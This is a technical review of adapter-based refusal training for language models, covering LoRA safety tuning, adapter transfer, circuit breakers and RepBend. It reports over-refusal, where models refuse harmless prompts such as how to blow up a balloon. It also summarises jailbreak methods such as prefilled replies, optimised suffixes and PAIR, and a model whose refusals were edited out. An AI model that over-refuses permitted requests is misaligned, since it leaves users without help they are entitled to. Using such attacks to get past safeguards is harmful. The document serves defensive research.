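The feed-forward part of each layer contains three weight matrices. Adapting only the up-projection, which expands the hidden state, worked as well as adapting all three, and better on coding. Adapting it in only the middle 16 of the 48 layers worked nearly as well, while adapting early or late layers gave a worse trade-off.

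Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't run an over-refusal test either, but they report a sign of it in the fully retrained models. The standard software for their coding tests starts each answer with a line announcing a Python script. They removed that line because it led these models to write code when they would otherwise often have refused. A coding test that begins the answer for the model can therefore hide over-refusal.

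### Why capability might survive

Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA leaves capability alone because its changes respond to different inputs from those that the original weights mainly respond to. Any weight matrix can be broken down by singular value decomposition into

W = USVᵀ

where the columns of V are input directions at right angles to one another, and the numbers on the diagonal of S give how strongly the matrix responds to each. The change that training makes to the matrix can be broken down in the same way. If its input directions are at right angles (orthogonal) to those of the original matrix, then an input that the original matrix relies on passes through the change without any effect.

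They compared the eight strongest directions of each by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for orthogonal directions and 1 for identical ones. In the matrices with the most overlap, the largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

The two methods do differ here, but this doesn't show that LoRA found special directions for safety, because its overlap is not much different from that of a random change. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016. Llama 3.1 8B has 224 relevant matrices, and with 64 pairs of directions in each, the largest cosine across all of them would be about 0.06 by chance. The original matrix also responds to thousands of weaker directions, and if it has full rank, no change can be orthogonal to all of them.

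Adapters that Mou and colleagues trained on 4,000 finance or coding examples overlapped more with the original directions than the refusal adapters did, and damaged general performance more. This suggests that refusal is easier to add than a new subject. Their measurements of hidden states support this more directly. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, yet it moved the hidden states less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks.

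If low overlap protects capability, reducing it further should help. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried this on their 14-billion-weight model. They took a finished adapter and removed the part that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of the original weights, on both the input and output sides. This made the model less safe, so they scaled up the rest of the adapter to compensate. The result was better than ordinary LoRA on mathematics and science but slightly worse on one of the two coding tests. They describe the gains as modest and inconsistent, so low overlap seems to explain at most part of why capability is preserved.

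They offer a different account, based on the rank. In a simplified model where both the old ability and the new one are linear maps, and the two use orthogonal inputs, they prove that LoRA's damage to the old ability is at most about

C × (r − r₀) / D

- r is the adapter's rank, and r₀ is the smallest rank that can represent the new behaviour. The bound applies when r is at least r₀.
- D is the intrinsic dimension of the old ability, a measure of how many directions it is spread across.
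- C is the error of a model that has lost the old ability and outputs zero every time.

Suppose refusal needs rank 1 and the developer picks rank 8. If the old ability has an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the largest value in the simulations, the damage is at most about 6% of C. At 15.5 the limit rises to 45%, and at 1.2 the formula guarantees no protection. In the same model, full fine-tuning erases the old ability completely.

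By this account, LoRA suits reasoning models because refusal is simple and reasoning is spread across many directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman inferred that reasoning is spread out but did not measure it. They think instruction-following is probably less spread out. That would explain their poor result on an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion weights, but not the mostly good results in the October study.

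### The over-refusal that was missing from these studies

Lee, Park and colleagues (January 2026) reported some of the missing numbers in *ThinkSafe*. As a baseline for their own method, they trained LoRA adapters for small Qwen3 reasoning models on DirectRefusal. The reasoning column shows the average score on four tests of mathematics and science.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR (%) | XSTest safe, refused (%) | Reasoning |
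|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Before | 52.80 | 5.2 | 44.95 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | DirectRefusal | 36.30 | 83.6 | 40.62 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Before | 51.10 | 1.2 | 64.87 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | DirectRefusal | 35.75 | 61.6 | 63.98 |
| Qwen3 4B | Before | 43.00 | 0.8 | 74.47 |
| Qwen3 4B | DirectRefusal | 36.20 | 32.0 | 74.29 |

The 4-billion-parameter model lost almost none of its reasoning ability, so by the standards of the earlier studies it avoided the safety tax. But it refused about a third of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and its attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak fell by less than seven percentage points.

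These models were smaller than the ones in the July 2025 study and used adapters of rank 32 on different matrices, so the rates don't transfer directly. Over-refusal also fell steeply as model size increased, and it might be even lower at 14 billion weights. Still, the training data was the same, and a model can score well on reasoning and still over-refuse.

LoRA had only a modest effect on WildJailbreak, but in the October study it stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded without it. The most likely reason is that SafeEdit's harmful requests are embedded in jailbreaks, whereas DirectRefusal mostly taught these models to refuse plain questions. On StrongREJECT, a set of plain harmful requests, the smallest model's ASR dropped from 66.45% to 11.82%.

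Lee and colleagues got a much better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts by changing the training replies. They told the original model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, let it write its own reasoning and refusal, and kept the replies that a safety classifier accepted. They also included harmless prompts with the model's ordinary answers. The smallest model refused only 6.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Its ASR on WildJailbreak was 37.95%, close to the DirectRefusal result. The experiment changed both the refusals and the mix of prompts, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

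Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, isolated the effect of the refusals by rewriting the safe replies in several ways while keeping the prompts the same. They used 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' data and added 1,024 ordinary instructions. They trained with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory. The results below are for adapters trained on the version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training. A cautious or partial answer to a harmless prompt counts as a refusal.

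| Safe replies in the training data | AdvBench ASR (%) | MaliciousInstruct ASR (%) | XSTest safe, refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 2 | 2 | 61 |
| Stock refusal only | 3 | 2 | 52 |
| Reasons only | 2 | 6 | 29 |
| Reasons that name the request | 4 | 5 | 20 |

Removing the opening apology from the training examples cut over-refusal by more than half. The model trained with apologies refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained on reasons alone explained how and still refused to help blow up a house. Moving the apology to the end of the reply reduced over-refusal from 61% to 40%.

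Kim and Kim conclude that a stock refusal phrase encourages the model to react to alarming words. This fits how the loss works, because when hundreds of replies open identically, the model can lower its loss a great deal by learning when to produce that opening, and words like "blow up" are an easy signal. Explaining why counterfeiting is illegal, by contrast, requires the model to work out what the request is about.

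The change raised ASR by a few points on MaliciousInstruct, another set of plain harmful requests. On Mistral 7B, ASR rose from 0% to 8% when the reasons named the request. Resistance to jailbreaks did not weaken on WildJailbreak, where Llama's ASR was 19% with apologies and reasons, and 17% with reasons alone.

### An adapter designed by another model

People chose the training data for all of these adapters. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (November 2026), Skye and Eam instead used GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model working as a coding agent, to choose the data. This was one small experiment, published as a post on the forum LessWrong, and its results are preliminary.

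Someone had edited the weights of Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, to remove its refusals. GPT-6.1 Sol had 12 hours and a server with one GPU to repair this edited model. It wrote training conversations, trained a LoRA adapter on them, looked at the results and tried again. Each attempt started with a new adapter on the edited model, so progress had to come from better data, not just more training.

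In one of its conversations, a user wants help telling a client that a repair is finished when nobody has started it. The assistant declines in one sentence, gives the reason and offers to help with an honest update. The user then asks for that update and gets it. This conversation trains a model both to refuse and to help on nearly the same subject. The refusal is also specific to the request, much like the replies that worked best for Kim and Kim.

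Skye and Eam split 675 questions from XSTest and StrongREJECT into a development set of 338 and a holdout set of 337. GPT-6.1 Sol could test its adapters on the development set any number of times, but could use the holdout set only after committing to a final choice. Repeated testing makes the development score unreliable, because the best of many attempts is partly the one that happens to suit those questions. The holdout set is used to measure how much of the improvement carries over to new questions.

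Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, graded each answer three times, and a combined score rewarded avoiding harm and being useful. Regardless of its score, an adapter was not allowed to give more harmful assistance than the stripped model or exceed that model's refusal rate on harmless questions by more than five percentage points.

GPT-6.1 Sol chose an adapter labelled C53, which it had trained on 1,098 distinct conversations, with some repeated to make 3,230. These are the holdout results:

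| Holdout measure | Official Gemma 4 12B | Stripped model | Stripped model with C53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assistance | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 1 of 663 (0.2%) |
| Harmless questions refused | 8 of 348 (2.3%) | 0 of 348 (0%) | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |
| Combined score | 79.52 | 45.51 | 93.30 |

The C53 adapter almost eliminated harmful assistance and did better on that measure than Google's official release, but it exceeded the limit on over-refusal. The stripped model refused no harmless questions, so the limit was 5%, or 17 of 348 judgments, and C53 had 25 refusals. Skye and Eam attribute the failure to imperfect generalisation from the development set, which is to be expected after so many attempts on the same questions.

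Chance may also have contributed to the failure. The 348 judgments come from grading 116 questions three times each. If the three gradings of a question usually agree, the 95% interval for the true refusal rate is about 3.7% to 13.4%, which includes values above and below the limit. With the official release as the baseline, the increase is 4.9 points, and the adapter would have passed.

The combined score rose well above the official model's despite three times as many refusals of harmless questions, so only the separate limit exposed the problem.

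The holdout set is also a fairly easy test. Its questions come from the same two collections as the development questions, and both collections are public, so the questions may have been in GPT-6.1 Sol's training data. Most of the questions are plain requests, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks. Skye and Eam report no scores for mathematics, general knowledge or coding, so the adapter's effect on capability is unknown.

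## A refusal adapter trained on WildJailbreak and moved to another model

A refusal adapter normally fits only one model, so a developer who changes models has to train a new adapter. In June 2025, Wang and colleagues tested a way to avoid this retraining in *Command-V*. They trained a refusal adapter on one Llama model and converted it for use on another, without training the second model. The converted adapters roughly halved successful jailbreaks, but one of the two models clearly refused more harmless prompts. The effect on other abilities is largely unknown.

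### An adapter that edits hidden states

Command-V's formula for editing a hidden state comes from *ReFT* (2024), whose name is short for representation fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used the version called DiReFT:

I(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

- h is the hidden state, which has d numbers: 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B.
- W₁ has r rows and d columns, and reduces h to r numbers. The rank r is 8 here.
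- b is a list of r constants.
- W₂ also has r rows and d columns. Its transpose, W₂ᵀ, expands the r numbers back to d.
- I(h) is the edited hidden state, which goes on to the next layer.

Each row of W₁ measures one feature of the hidden state, and the matching row of W₂ is the direction the adapter pushes in response. The push can therefore be large for a jailbreak and small for a recipe request. If W₁ were all zeros, the adapter would act as a fixed steering vector, a simpler technique that adds the same vector for every prompt.

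*ReFT* also describes a stricter version, LoReFT, which keeps its directions at right angles to each other and overwrites the hidden state along them. It did slightly better than DiReFT on commonsense reasoning but takes longer to train. A rank of 8 is probably enough, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that this kind of adapter often works well at rank 4 and above.

Wang and colleagues put one of these edits in every other layer. On the 8B model, each edit has 2 × 8 × 4,096 + 8 = 65,544 trained parameters, so the edits in 16 layers total about 1.05 million, or 0.013% of the model's parameters. The share is about 0.02% on the 3B model, and both are below the paper's stated upper limit of 0.04%.

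The edits apply only to the last token of the prompt. In these models, a token's hidden state can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole request. The model also uses it to predict the first token of the reply, and refusal training has much of its effect at the start of the reply. Later tokens can draw on the edited hidden states too, so editing one token can change the whole reply.

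### Converting the adapter

The two models' hidden states have different lengths, and a given position in one has no fixed counterpart in the other. Command-V therefore needs a way to translate between them. These are the steps for moving an adapter from the 3B model (the donor) to the 8B model (the recipient):

1. Run both models on the same 1,030 prompts from LIMA, a collection of ordinary questions and writing tasks. At each layer, record the hidden state of the last prompt token. This gives a matrix Y with 1,030 rows and 3,072 columns for the donor, and a matrix X with 1,030 rows and 4,096 columns for the recipient.
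2. Match layers by relative depth. The donor has 28 layers and the recipient has 32, so the donor's layer 14 corresponds to the recipient's layer 16.
3. For each matched pair of layers, fit one linear map in each direction by least squares. The map from recipient to donor is X⁺Y, and the map back is Y⁺X, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a standard way to compute a least-squares solution.
4. When the recipient reads a prompt, convert its hidden state to the donor's form, compute the donor's edit W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), convert that edit back, and add it to the recipient's original hidden state.

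The third step took 6.35 seconds on average on a laptop, while training an adapter on WildJailbreak took up to 22 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Someone still has to train the donor model's adapter, so the method saves time by reusing it.

The maps for all 14 pairs of layers contain about 350 million numbers, some 500 times as many as the adapter itself. A developer doesn't have to keep them, because multiplying W₁ and W₂ by the maps once gives an ordinary rank-8 DiReFT adapter for the recipient. Direct training on the 8B model could therefore in principle have found an adapter very similar to the converted one.

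The conversion loses information. With only 1,030 prompts and thousands of dimensions, many different maps can fit the recorded hidden states perfectly. The pseudoinverse gives the smallest such map, which ignores any part of a hidden state that isn't a combination of the recorded ones. For the 8B model, the ignored part spans about three quarters of the 4,096 dimensions. If jailbreaks affect that part in a way ordinary questions never do, the converted adapter can't respond to the difference.

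A low conversion error doesn't guarantee a good transfer. Wang and colleagues tried choosing the layer pairings with the smallest error, but this mostly picked the recipient's earliest layers and worked poorly. *PRISM* (2026), which moves steering directions from smaller models to larger ones, fits the conversion more cautiously, by reducing the hidden states to their main components and then applying ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients.

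### The effect on jailbreaks

Wang and colleagues trained for six passes over 10,000 disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, both harmful and benign. They tested on all 2,000 harmful evaluation prompts, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The third column of numbers in the table gives the lowest attack success rate (ASR) across checkpoints, which are copies of the adapter saved during training.

| Model | Before, ASR (%) | Trained directly, final (%) | Trained directly, lowest checkpoint (%) | Transferred adapter (%) |
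|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.30 | 12.20 | 5.65 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.85 | 28.55 | 21.05 | 20.40 |

On the 8B model, the adapter moved from the smaller model allowed 408 successful attacks, fewer than the 571 allowed by the adapter trained directly on the 8B model. On the 3B model, the directly trained adapter did better.

The transferred adapters cut ASR by 45% on the 8B model and 48% on the 3B model. On the models where they were trained, the same two adapters cut it by 61% and 23%. The second adapter had about twice the effect on the new model, which is odd if transfer only copies a behaviour. Part of the effect may come from the conversion itself, which could disturb the recipient model, making it more likely to refuse. Transferring an adapter unrelated to safety and measuring ASR again would test this, but Wang and colleagues report no such control.

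Many attacks still succeed even in the better results, although the training and test prompts come from the same dataset. Mou and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on a different collection and cut the 8B model's ASR on these prompts from 18.30% to 0.45%. Their starting figure is about half of the 36.85% here, probably in part because they used an earlier version of Llama Guard, so the final scores aren't directly comparable. But their relative reduction is much larger. Some of that advantage may come from an adapter that also refuses more harmless prompts, which Mou and colleagues didn't test.

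### Why the final checkpoint wasn't the best

On both models, ASR was lower at some point during training than at the end. Wang and colleagues don't explain this, but there are at least two plausible reasons. Training rewards the adapter for reproducing the exact wording of the example replies, and it can keep getting better at this after its refusals have stopped generalising. The adapter might also first learn from the harmful examples to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, then learn from the benign examples to answer more of those prompts, including some harmful ones.

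Luck with the test prompts is a less likely explanation. Suppose 20 checkpoints all had a true ASR of 12%. On 2,000 independent prompts, each measured score would have a standard deviation of

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0073

or 0.73 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent scores would on average be about 1.9 standard deviations below the true rate, at 10.6%. That is still far above 5.65%. WildJailbreak's prompts repeat the same underlying requests, so the real sampling error is larger, but the 5.65% checkpoint probably did refuse more jailbreaks.

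Choosing that checkpoint by its test score and reporting 5.65% as the defence's result would still be a mistake. Skye and Eam used a separate holdout set to avoid this. Choosing by ASR alone also favours whichever checkpoint refuses most, and the paper gives only one over-refusal rate for each directly trained model. If the second explanation is right, the 5.65% checkpoint refused more harmless prompts than the final one. *ReFT* tunes its settings on separate development sets, which for a refusal adapter should contain both harmless and harmful prompts.

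The choice of checkpoint also affects how transfer compares with direct training. The transferred adapter beats the final 8B checkpoint by 8.15 points, but it beats the lowest one by only 0.65 points, or 13 prompts out of 2,000, which is well within chance. A directly trained adapter chosen on separate prompts might score anywhere between the two. The preprint's abstract claims that Command-V "matches or exceeds" direct fine-tuning, while the abstract of the version that Wang and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 claims only that it matches.

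### Over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, people read each model's replies to 221 adversarial benign prompts. This number matches neither of the two totals in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, but every reported rate corresponds to a whole number of refusals out of 221. The intervals below use the Wilson method.

| Model and version | Harmless prompts refused | Rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
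| 3B, before | 7 of 221 | 3.17 | 1.5 to 6.4 |
| 3B, trained directly | 19 of 221 | 8.60 | 5.6 to 13.0 |
| 3B, transferred adapter | 32 of 221 | 14.48 | 10.4 to 19.7 |
| 8B, before | 3 of 221 | 1.36 | 0.5 to 3.9 |
| 8B, trained directly | 5 of 221 | 2.26 | 1.0 to 5.2 |
| 8B, transferred adapter | 10 of 221 | 4.52 | 2.5 to 8.1 |

Two versions can have a real difference even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to calculate an interval for each difference. These calculations treat the versions as if each had answered a separate sample of prompts.

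On the 3B model, the transferred adapter raised over-refusal by 11.3 points, with a 95% interval of 6.1 to 16.8. This is the only well-supported difference in the table. Direct training raised over-refusal by 5.4 points, with an interval of 1.0 to 10.2. That increase is probably real, but the interval would include zero if the human raters had classed three of the 19 refusals as answers.

The two adapters differ by 5.9 points on the 3B model, with an interval of −0.1 to 11.9, so the difference could be due to chance. All the differences on the 8B model could also be due to chance. The largest, between the base model and the transferred adapter, is 3.2 points, with an interval of −0.1 to 6.9.

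All the versions answered the same prompts, so comparing their answers prompt by prompt could settle some of these cases where the totals alone can't. If the transferred adapter on the 3B model refused all 19 prompts that the trained one refused, plus 13 more, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two adapters refused mostly different prompts, chance would still be a reasonable explanation.

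On the 3B model, direct training looks better than transfer, with fewer successful attacks and fewer harmless prompts refused. On the 8B model, the transferred adapter stopped more attacks than the final trained one, though it may also have refused more harmless prompts. Transfer therefore makes most sense for someone who can't train the recipient model.

### Capability and other pairs of models

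The 2025 paper reports no capability test for the refusal adapters. In an online summary of the version that Wang and colleagues published in 2026, the 8B model scores 85.75% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, before transfer and 86.43% after. The difference is about eight of the 1,172 questions. The summary doesn't identify the adapter, so it may not be the refusal adapter.

When Wang and colleagues transferred a different adapter, for step-by-step reasoning, some recipient models followed instructions less well, switched languages or produced incoherent text. Similar damage could make a refusal adapter look better than it is, because Llama Guard would probably classify nonsense as safe. Widespread nonsense seems unlikely here, since people read all the replies to the benign prompts and would have noticed it. Smaller losses in mathematics or coding could easily have gone unnoticed,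 so there is reason to test for them properly.

The refusal experiment also used two Llama models that Wang and colleagues found were often better candidates for transfer than others. They found that refusal transferred less well between models with dissimilar architectures, and they had no reliable way to predict which pairs would work.

Other researchers have had some success with similar methods. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) used smaller models to align larger ones in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), a safety vector taken from one model made another safer and left its scores on ordinary tasks broadly stable, though the safety gain varied between models.

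Transfer can also fail for one behaviour and succeed for a very similar one. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that change the language of a reply from one Gemma model to another. For some languages, the transferred vector worked about as well as one made for the second model, and for others it barely worked.

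## Circuit breakers: adapters that disrupt harmful internal states

A circuit breaker is a LoRA adapter that disturbs a model's hidden states when it reads or writes harmful text, so the model can't continue coherently. Ordinary refusal training mostly affects how a reply begins, so if an attacker gets the model past the opening, it may complete the harmful reply. In their first tests, circuit breakers cut successful attacks by about 90% with almost no loss of capability. But the published Llama version failed to answer nearly half of a set of disguised harmless requests, and later teams got mixed results on other models.

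Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced circuit breakers in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Andy Zou had also led the team that built AdvBench. Zou, Phan and colleagues argue that jailbreaks can take endless forms but all aim at the same harmful outputs, so a defence that acts on the hidden states behind those outputs doesn't need examples of every attack. It can also intervene at each token of the reply.

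The defence still needs examples of each kind of harm. When Zou and colleagues trained separate adapters on six categories of harm, each adapter worked best on its own category, and its protection against the others depended largely on how similar they were to that category.

### The training objective

Training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful replies, which a model without safety training wrote. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and the prompts from XSTest. At each step, the base model and the adapted model process the same text, and two losses compare their hidden states at layers 10 and 20:

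L_harm = max(0, cos(h, h′))

L_retain = ‖h − h′‖

- h is the base model's hidden state, and h′ is the hidden state with the adapter on.
- cos(h, h′) is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle.
- ‖h − h′‖ is the distance between them.

The first loss applies to harmful text and the second to retained text. Taking the maximum with zero means that training gains nothing by turning a harmful state beyond a right angle. The total loss at step t of T is

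L = α(1 − t/2T) × L_harm + α(t/2T) × L_retain

where α is a constant, 10 for Llama 3 8B and 5 for Mistral 7B. For Llama, the two weights start at 10 and 0, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 each. Training therefore concentrates on disrupting harmful states first, and protects ordinary ones more strongly as it goes on.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the base model's was h = (3, 4). The table shows both losses for several adapted states.

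| Adapted state h′ | Cosine with h | Loss if the text is harmful | Loss if the text is retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.47 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| (40, −30) | 0 | 0 | 50.25 |

Doubling the vector to (6, 8) doesn't lower the loss on harmful text, because the direction stays the same. Once the vector is at a right angle to the original, its length still makes no difference. Zou and colleagues found that the hidden states often became much longer when the circuit breaker took effect.

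Halfway through training, if a harmful text has a cosine of 0.6 and a retained text has moved by a distance of 1, the total loss is 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 1 = 7. Training can lower it by turning the harmful state further from its original direction or by moving the retained state back toward its original position.

The adapter modifies every weight matrix in layers 0 to 20 and leaves the later layers unchanged. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

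### Why the model may produce nonsense

The loss on harmful text does not specify what the new hidden state should be. In a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the directions at right angles to h span 4,095 dimensions, and any of them satisfies the loss. The unmodified later layers then receive hidden states unlike those they normally process, and the output can become meaningless. Zou and colleagues suggest that training could instead push harmful states towards a refusal or towards ending the reply, but they left this for later work.

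Llama 3 already refused most plain harmful requests, so the team added examples of refusals to its retain set to preserve its polite refusals. They also deleted the user's request from some harmful examples and kept the harmful reply, to train the adapter on text that appears after a refusal has failed. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 2.5% to 0.6%, but it also lowered the score on MT-Bench, which tests open-ended conversation, from 8.0 to 7.7.

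Under attack, a model often begins a harmful answer, but the disruption then turns its output into meaningless text before it reveals anything useful.

HarmBench's classifier should count nonsense as a failed attack. A phrase matcher counts it as a successful attack on harmful prompts and as a normal answer on harmless ones, which hides over-refusal. For their over-refusal test, Zou and colleagues therefore added a perplexity check, which can catch text to which a language model assigns very low probability.

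For someone with a harmless request, a nonsensical reply is worse than a refusal because it gives no explanation. The team suggests detecting the disrupted hidden states, stopping the reply and showing a message instead.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the adapters on HarmBench requests, scored the responses with HarmBench's classifier, and checked its classifications by hand. They did not report ASR on AdvBench or WildJailbreak. The table shows five of their ten test conditions and the average over all ten.

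| Attack | Mistral 7B, before (%) | Mistral 7B, with adapter (%) | Llama 3 8B, before (%) | Llama 3 8B, with adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Optimised suffix | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Repeated rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Optimised input vectors | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
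| Average of all ten | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The fourth row is the best evidence for the idea behind the method. Llama 3 usually refused plain requests, but when the attacker wrote the first words of a compliant reply, it continued the reply 84.9% of the time. The adapter reduced this to 3.3%. PAIR, which rewrites a request until the model answers, was the most successful attack on the adapted Mistral model, perhaps because the final version looks innocent enough to produce fairly ordinary hidden states.

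Capability hardly changed. MT-Bench scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama. The average of six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 on Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 on Llama. The largest drop among the six was about two points, on the commonsense test HellaSwag.

The team also compared the adapter with a simpler defence, a small trained classifier that leaves the model unchanged. It reads the hidden states during the reply and stops generation if it detects harm. At the same over-refusal rate on Llama, the classifier cut the average ASR over five conditions from 32.6% to 6.8%, and the circuit breaker cut it to 3.1%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from acting on hidden states throughout the reply, whether or not an adapter changes them.

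### Over-refusal on disguised requests

XSTest was in the retain set, so it couldn't be a fair test of over-refusal. Zou and colleagues instead used 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, or from 11 requests to 31. The 95% interval for the increase is 1.5 to 6.6 percentage points. Mistral's rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, which could be chance.

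Few everyday requests resemble jailbreaks, so this test could miss over-refusal on harmless prompts that do. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the published circuit breaker models on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. They also trained their own circuit breakers on a different mixture of data. The ASR below is an average over eight attacks, and the capability score an average over eight tests.

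| Model | ASR (%) | Harmless prompts not answered (%) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 34.00 | 8.0 | 67.14 |
| Published circuit breaker | 7.96 | 47.6 | 66.47 |
| Retrained circuit breaker | 8.56 | 10.8 | 66.58 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 60.64 | 0.0 | 59.18 |
| Published circuit breaker | 11.70 | 18.0 | 58.93 |
| Retrained circuit breaker | 19.19 | 2.4 | 58.97 |

The published Llama model failed to answer 47.6% of the harmless prompts, compared with 8.0% for the base model. These rates are consistent with 250 prompts, not the 210 that the paper gives. Even with so few prompts, the 95% interval for the published model is 41.5% to 53.8%, far above the base model's rate.

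The retrained Llama model had almost the same ASR and left only 10.8% unanswered, so the objective alone doesn't cause over-refusal this severe. The new training data included WildGuardMix, which contains both plain and disguised requests. Disguised harmless examples in the retain set could plausibly explain the improvement, as they did in the WildJailbreak team's own experiments. But Yousefpour and colleagues also changed α and the number of steps. On Mistral, the retrained version stopped fewer attacks.

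The safety results for the published models also differed. Yousefpour and colleagues found that the Llama version complied with 13.4% of plain HarmBench requests, compared with 1.2% in the original paper. They also found a higher compliance rate for the base model, 22.2% compared with the original 12.4%, so they may have used a different selection of requests.

### Trying it on newer models

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (February 2026), Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues used circuit breakers as a baseline for their own defence. They trained rank-16 adapters on layers 0 to 20 of four newer models. They trained for 500 steps instead of 150 because preliminary runs had suggested that these models needed longer to reroute harmful states well while preserving ordinary ones.

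The safety score below is 100 minus the average harmfulness score that StrongREJECT's graders gave to replies under 12 jailbreaks. The fluency score is another model's rating, rescaled to 0–100. IFEval tests whether a model follows harmless instructions.

| Model | Safety, before → after | Fluency, before → after | IFEval, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 83.2 | 100.0 → 0.9 | 65.7 → 46.3 | 56.8 → 56.5 |
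| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 87.4 | 100.0 → 3.3 | 81.1 → 35.0 | 72.3 → 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 74.3 | 99.8 → 99.4 | 84.5 → 85.3 | 68.2 → 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 → 86.2 | 99.8 → 1.9 | 80.2 → 77.0 | 74.3 → 73.1 |

The fluency scores are very low on three of the models, but they come from replies to plain harmful requests, where the method is expected to produce nonsense. Assogba and colleagues count fluency as a third of each model's overall utility, so circuit breakers lose points partly for working as designed. Some of the nonsense probably replaced clear refusals, though, which is a real loss.

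The IFEval scores are stronger evidence of damage, because the instructions are harmless. Gemma 2 9B lost more than half of its IFEval score, while its MMLU score hardly changed. The adapter made Qwen2.5 7B much safer and lowered its IFEval score by only 3.2 points.

The adapter did little harm to Llama 3.1 8B, but it also gave little protection. The average harmfulness score fell by about a fifth, from 32.5 to 25.7, whereas the original team had cut ASR on Llama 3 8B by 90%. The attacks and scoring differ, but a gap this large suggests that the adapter seldom took effect. Chua and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern, with a large reduction in ASR on Llama 3.1 8B and a small one on Qwen2.5 7B. Developers can't assume that one team's code, or the settings used for one model, will work on another model.

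### RepBend

Yousefpour and colleagues had retrained circuit breakers to compare them with RepBend, their own successor to the method. RepBend also trains a LoRA adapter to move harmful hidden states away from the base model's, but it measures the movement by distance instead of angle. Its loss is

L = ½‖v_safe‖ − α‖v_harm‖ − βS + γK

- v_safe is the change that the adapter makes to a hidden state on safe text, which includes ordinary conversations and harmful requests followed by refusals. Training keeps this change small.
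- v_harm is the change on harmful requests followed by harmful replies. The minus sign rewards a large change.
- S is the average cosine similarity between the adapted model's hidden states on different harmful requests, with either kind of reply.
- K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the adapted model's next-token probabilities have moved from the base model's on safe prompts.
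- α, β and γ are weights, set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. This α is unrelated to the one in the circuit breaker loss.

In the two-number example, moving a harmful state from (4, −3) to (40, −30) does not lower the circuit breaker loss, but it lowers the second term of RepBend's loss from about −3.5 to −25.1. That term has no lower limit, so the size of the final change depends on the other terms and on when training stops. This may be one reason Yousefpour and colleagues sometimes found RepBend sensitive to its settings, especially the weights.

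Unlike the circuit breaker loss, the term S gives harmful states a direction to move in. It pulls the hidden states on harmful requests towards one another, including those followed by refusals. Since the first term holds the refusal states near their original positions, the others should move towards refusal. Setting β to zero made the Llama model much less safe. A model trained with RepBend can still produce nonsense, however. When forced to start a harmful reply, the Llama model continued with random tokens.

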